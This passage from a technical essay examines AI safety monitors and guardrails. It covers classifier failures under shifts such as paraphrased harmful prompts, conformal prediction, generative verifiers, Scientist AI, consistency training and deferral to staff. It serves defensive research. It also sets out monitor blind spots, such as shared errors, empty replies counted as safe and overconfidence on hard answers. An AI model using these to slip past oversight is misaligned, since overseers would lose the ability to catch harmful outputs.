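Variety among harmless prompts can also set off the detector. When Leong mixed harmless prompts from several sources, the share of streams with a false alarm rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Recalibrating the detector on similarly mixed prompts brought the share down to 2.6%. One of the small classifiers also rated 62% of the creative-writing prompts as unsafe. Leong removed those prompts before the test, and some may have been harmful, but the figure suggests that a change of genre could greatly increase a monitor's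 own false alarms.

The other half of the study used conformal prediction to try to repair the classifiers' decisions after an alarm. This method gives each input a set of possible labels instead of a single one. If the calibration data and the new data come from the same distribution, the set contains the true label at a chosen rate, here 90%. The classifier abstains when the set contains both labels or neither. To adapt to a shift, Leong's software used a form of importance weighting that gave more weight to the calibration examples most similar to the new inputs.

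The table shows how often the set contained the true label, in percent, before and after a switch to paraphrased harmful prompts.

| Classifier | Before the shift | After, without weights | After, with weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (small) | 91.0 | 39.5 | 78.5 |
| Text-Moderation (small) | 88.0 | 36.5 | 37.0 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 89.0 | 17.5 | 19.0 |
| ShieldGemma | 91.5 | 19.0 | 19.5 |

The weights made almost no difference for three of the four classifiers. The software estimates them with a logistic regression trained to distinguish old inputs from new ones using the classifier's internal features. With hundreds or thousands of features and only a few hundred examples, the regression separated the two groups perfectly. Every calibration example then received the minimum weight, which has much the same effect as no weighting, and the software gave no warning. Reducing the features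 to 32 dimensions fixed this in a test on another set of harmful prompts, where Llama Guard's coverage rose from 55.5% to 88.5%.

The drops in the table overstate the effect of paraphrasing. All the calibration prompts were harmless and all the new ones were labelled "harmful", so the labels changed along with the wording. Some of the "harmful" prompts were also mislabelled, because the language model that wrote the paraphrases sometimes refused and its refusals ended up in the data. None of the tests isolated the effect of moving from easy prompts to hard ones.

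### Generative verifiers

A discriminative monitor gives its score in one step. In *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) trained language models to assess solutions by generating text. The simplest version reads a problem and a solution, then answers "Is the answer correct?" with "Yes" or "No", and its score is the probability of "Yes". The stronger version writes out a check of each step before it answers. It does this 32 times with random variation, and its final score is the average probability of "Yes".

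The researchers trained the stronger version of the verifier on school arithmetic, using written checks of solutions as examples. A larger language model wrote these checks after being given a correct solution, and the researchers kept only the checks that reached the right verdict. They also trained the verifiers to solve problems, which made the verifiers better at checking.

One example is a problem about two streaming services that cost $10 each, with 20% off for buying both. The solution being checked counts only one of the services. A discriminative verifier gave it a score of 0.999, while a generative verifier detected the mistake and gave it 0.0015.

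The test of easy-to-hard generalization applied verifiers trained only on school arithmetic to harder mathematics. For each problem, each verifier picked the best of 32 solutions. The table gives the percentage of problems solved in four parts of MMLU.

| Subject | One solution, no verifier | Discriminative verifier | Generative verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary mathematics | 80.1 | 90.6 | 91.1 |
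| High-school mathematics | 52.2 | 74.8 | 76.1 |
| College mathematics | 47.6 | 53.0 | 56.1 |
| Abstract algebra | 37.9 | 50.0 | 53.5 |

The generative verifier's lead grows with difficulty, but it is small throughout. The last two subjects have only 100 test questions each, so the largest lead amounts to three or four questions. The evidence is stronger on MATH, the set of competition problems, where the generative verifier needed about five solutions per problem to match the discriminative verifier's performance with 32.

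The advantage seems to come from the written reasoning, because the version that answers "Yes" or "No" immediately did about as well as the discriminative verifier or slightly better. Both kinds of verifier model the verdict given the solution, so the advantage is not evidence for generative classifiers.

Choosing the best solution is easier than monitoring, as with the reward models of Sun and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues also measured how often the verifiers classified individual solutions correctly, and the generative ones were more accurate at every model size tested. But the scores may need a different threshold on harder problems. In one of their MATH examples, the generative verifier found a real error but still gave the solution a score of 0.438, so a monitor that rejects everything below 0.4 would have accepted it.

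*Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) uses generative verifiers to train language models in a range of subjects beyond mathematics, but its verifiers compare each answer with a reference answer. The company with the monitor has no such reference for the answers its staff can't judge.

### A generative model that checks a classifier

Che, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Verifier Networks*, keep the discriminative classifier and add a generative model of p(x|y) to check it. The classifier chooses a label, and the generative model estimates how probable the input is given that label. The system rejects the input if that probability is below a threshold that 95% of inputs from the training distribution exceed. Setting the threshold requires no examples from outside that distribution, and the same verifier can check a new classifier without being retrained.

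The generative model is a variational autoencoder, which compresses an image into a short code and reconstructs it from the code and the label. Such a network can ignore the label if the code already contains enough information to reconstruct the image. Che and colleagues therefore penalise any information about the label in the code. If the classifier then labels an image unlike the training data as a plane, the network should reconstruct something like a plane, and the mismatch with the original image lowers p(x|y).

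With a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, the verifier rejected 98.4% of the house-number images that earlier density models had failed to detect. Without the penalty on the code, it rejected 62.6%. On image captioning, where the "label" is a whole sentence, it rejected only 35% to 56% of foreign images.

Che and colleagues also tried Glow as the generative model and report an AUROC of about 0.98 on the house numbers. This is puzzling because Nalisnick and colleagues had found that Glow gives these images much higher likelihoods than familiar ones, and Che and colleagues report the same tendency. A detector that rejects images with low likelihoods should therefore do badly on the house numbers. Che and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy.

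Their tests used images from entirely different collections, not harder images of the same kind. The monitor with two bell curves suggests what would happen with harder images. Suppose the verifier learns the true distribution of scores for correct and incorrect answers. It accepts a "correct" label for any score between −0.96 and 2.96. An answer with a score of 0.1 passes easily, although it has a 45% chance of being incorrect. Since the monitor labels answers "correct" only when they score above 0, the verifier rejects "correct" labels only for scores above 2.96, where the monitor is almost always right.

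If the verifier learns only from easy answers, it instead rejects nearly every hard one. It fails in either case to pick out the hard answers that the monitor gets wrong. Detecting that both labels fit an answer about equally well requires comparing p(x|y) for the two labels, as a generative classifier does.

### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues suggest judging an output by its predicted consequences, rather than by its resemblance to labelled examples as in the proposals so far. Their paper *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes Scientist AI, a system that estimates how likely statements are to be true and has no goals of its own. As a guardrail, it would estimate the probability that another AI system's proposed action leads to harm, and the action would not go ahead if that probability was too high. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an AI agent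 that proposes to install a software patch. The guardrail would estimate the chances that the patch fixes the vulnerability, interrupts an essential service or creates a new weakness.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed version. Software first sorts the training data into direct observations, such as measurements and proofs, and claims that someone made. If an author wrote X, the data contain the fact "the author wrote X", and the truth of X is a hidden variable that the model has to infer.

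This inference works like that of a generative classifier. Suppose a claim has a 50% chance of being true, and an author would make it 80% of the time if it were true and 40% of the time if it were false. By Bayes' rule, the author's statement raises the claim's probability to 67%. A second, equally reliable author who independently makes the same claim raises it to 80%, but one who copies the first leaves it at 67%. A model can imitate text without distinguishing independent authors from those who copy.

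The guardrail calculates how much an action would raise the log-odds of harm compared with doing nothing. If the probability of harm is 1% with the action and 0.1% without it, the odds are about ten times as high with the action, and the log-odds rise by 2.3. The system abstains if the rise exceeds a set limit.

A well-calibrated model should be uncertain about an unfamiliar action, but uncertainty alone need not stop the action. If only 1 in 1,000 actions causes harm and the model has no further information about this one, its best estimate of the probability of harm is still 0.1%. The 2025 proposal partly addresses this problem because its guardrail would also raise a warning if harm is plausible under any reasonable interpretation of the safety rules, and could reject questions whose premises are extremely improbable.

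The evidence is theoretical. Bengio and colleagues prove that the probability of ending up with a dangerous predictor is at most C × R. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training loss before training, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. They argue that R is tiny because a dangerous predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. They expect C to be small because training never rewards a predictor for the effects of its answers. They have not measured either quantity, and there is no finished algorithm yet for sorting the data.

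The theorem also doesn't cover honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, or address whether the data contain enough information to recognise the relevant dangers. These are the main concerns for a company whose monitor was trained only on easy answers.

AI developers can already use a guardrail of this general form without the Bayesian training. The guardrail in *OSGuard* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that operate computers, is a prompted language model. It takes the user's instruction, the state of the screen and the proposed action, then allows the action or blocks it as unrelated or unsafe. When it blocks an action, it outputs a reason so the agent can try again.

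AISI's *Probabilistic Methods*, part of the research agenda for its Alignment Project, lists open questions about Scientist AI, including which language to write the prior in and how to check whether training has reached the intended distribution when that distribution is hard to sample from. AISI also wants benchmarks that compare the trustworthiness of Scientist AI's answers with that of existing systems.

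### Consistency training without labels

AISI's Alignment Project, which funds research on reducing risks from misaligned AI systems, includes consistency training among its topics. AISI's *Methods for Post-training and Elicitation* describes consistency training as a way to supervise AI systems on tasks that people can't cheaply label. Its main example is Wen and colleagues' Internal Coherence Maximization, which searches for labels that are mutually predictable and consistent. A company could apply this method directly to answers that are hard to label and train a monitor on the resulting labels.

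AISI points out that the published successes involve short questions with obvious variants that need consistent answers, such as "if A, then B" and the equivalent "if not B, then not A". For a long answer, the model would first have to find which other questions are relevant. Nobody knows whether checking small groups of answers is enough to make all of them consistent.

Checking a model's claims in pairs can miss a contradiction. Suppose a model says that design A is better than B, B is better than C, and C is better than A. Any two of these claims can be true together, but all three can't. With ten designs in a circle like this, only checking all ten claims together would reveal the contradiction.

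AISI also notes that consistency methods have often failed to provide a useful signal for training reward models, which are similar to monitors. AISI's *Learning Theory* raises the question of whether these methods still work if the model's weights are adversarial to human values. The labels come from the model's predictions, so a consistent set of labels could reflect its values instead of the truth. One possible remedy is to add labels for easy answers, but the combined loss that Canavan and colleagues tried didn't reliably help.

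The same page also includes the question of how each choice in a model's design and training affects which function it learns, out of the many that fit the training data. One such choice is whether to model p(y|x) or p(x|y).

### Deferring to people when monitors disagree

A company could also run two monitors and have staff decide when the monitors disagree. Suppose each monitor catches 90% of bad outputs and has a 1% false alarm rate, as before. The system blocks an output if both monitors flag it and sends it to staff if only one does. The table shows the results for a million outputs, first if the monitors' errors are independent and then if the monitors have half of their errors in common.

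| Monitors that flag the output | Independent errors: bad / good | Half of errors shared: bad / good |
|---|---|---|
| Both (blocked) | 810 / 100 | 850 / 4,995 |
| One (sent to staff) | 180 / 19,780 | 100 / 9,990 |
| Neither (released) | 10 / 979,120 | 50 / 984,015 |

With independent errors, 89% of the blocked outputs are bad and only 10 bad ones get through. If half the errors are shared, only 15% of the blocked outputs are bad and 50 bad ones get through. The classifiers also disagree less often in the second case, which leaves staff fewer outputs to review, so a drop in disagreement can be a sign that monitoring has become less accurate.

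Two monitors trained on the same easy answers are likely to make the same errors, because both may learn the same shortcut, such as trusting short answers. Using a generative and a discriminative classifier could help, since the two can rely on a spurious feature to very different degrees, as they did in the synthetic experiments. But they can also agree on every label, as LDA and logistic regression do in the symmetric Gaussian example when trained on easy answers. LDA is overconfident in that example. If the system deferred to staff whenever only one classifier was at least 95% sure that an answer was correct, staff would review the answers with scores between 0.42 and 1.47, which LDA alone would have accepted.

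Disagreement between classifiers that were not trained to disagree is not a dependable sign of unfamiliar input. Leong added 20 random tokens to harmful prompts and compared the scores of two safety classifiers. Only 6 of 49 cases (12%) had a score gap above a threshold that 5% of normal inputs would cross. Detectron did much better on images and medical data, but it trains classifiers to disagree on new inputs while still fitting the old ones.

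Deferral also assumes that staff can judge the outputs they receive. If they can't, the company has to withhold those outputs or get more evidence. AISI points out that abstaining on difficult inputs also removes them from the data that the overseer learns from. It asks whether a method can abstain on unsafe or uncertain items and still learn as much as possible. Progress may depend on better detection of shift. In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut notes that researchers have studied such detection less for AI agents than for tasks such as image classification.

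### Cost and overconfidence

Some of these monitors may be too expensive to run on every output. A generative verifier that writes 32 checks per answer would write 32 million for a million outputs. Shortening the checks to save money can stop the monitor from working. When Leong limited three reasoning models to 16 tokens per verdict, none returned a valid score in 100 attempts, because their hidden reasoning used up the limit. Software that treats an empty reply as "safe" would approve every output.

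To save compute, a fast monitor can screen all outputs, and a slower one can check only those the first one flags. In the base-rate example, this cuts the number of slow checks from a million to 10,890. The second monitor can remove most of the false alarms, but it can't catch the 100 bad outputs that the first one missed.

Overconfidence is harder to fix. Averaging 32 written checks removes random errors, but if the verifier has learned a concept incorrectly, all 32 may contain the same mistake and the average will be confidently wrong. Conformal prediction can correct overconfidence if the company has labelled examples like those in deployment, but it lacks these for the hard answers. Bengio and colleagues aim for calibrated probabilities from the start and would leave a safety margin for approximation errors, though someone still has to decide how large it should be.

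### Validation where no ground truth exists

Even when people can judge the outputs, it is hard to measure how many bad ones a monitor misses. In the base-rate example, 100 of the 989,110 unflagged outputs are bad, so staff would have to check about 9,900 to find one on average. If they check 3,000 and find nothing wrong, they can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 1 in 1,000 unflagged outputs are bad, which was the rate of bad outputs before they had a monitor.

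AISI's agenda includes research on estimating the probability of outputs too rare to find by random sampling. Its definition of the problem requires a precisely specified distribution of inputs and a yes/no property of the output. "This code deletes a file" could be such a property, but "this research advice is wrong" is much harder to define in a way that a computer can check.

For some tasks, such as advice on experimental design, people can find out later whether an answer was right. A company could record the monitor's predictions and score them when the experiments are finished. This would test the monitor on hard answers, which a set of easy labels cannot do. However, nobody runs the experiments that the monitor blocks, so the results show how often it approves bad advice but not how often it rejects good advice. To find that out, the company would have to follow some of the rejected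 advice, which is reasonable if the experiment is cheap and harmless but not if it is dangerous.
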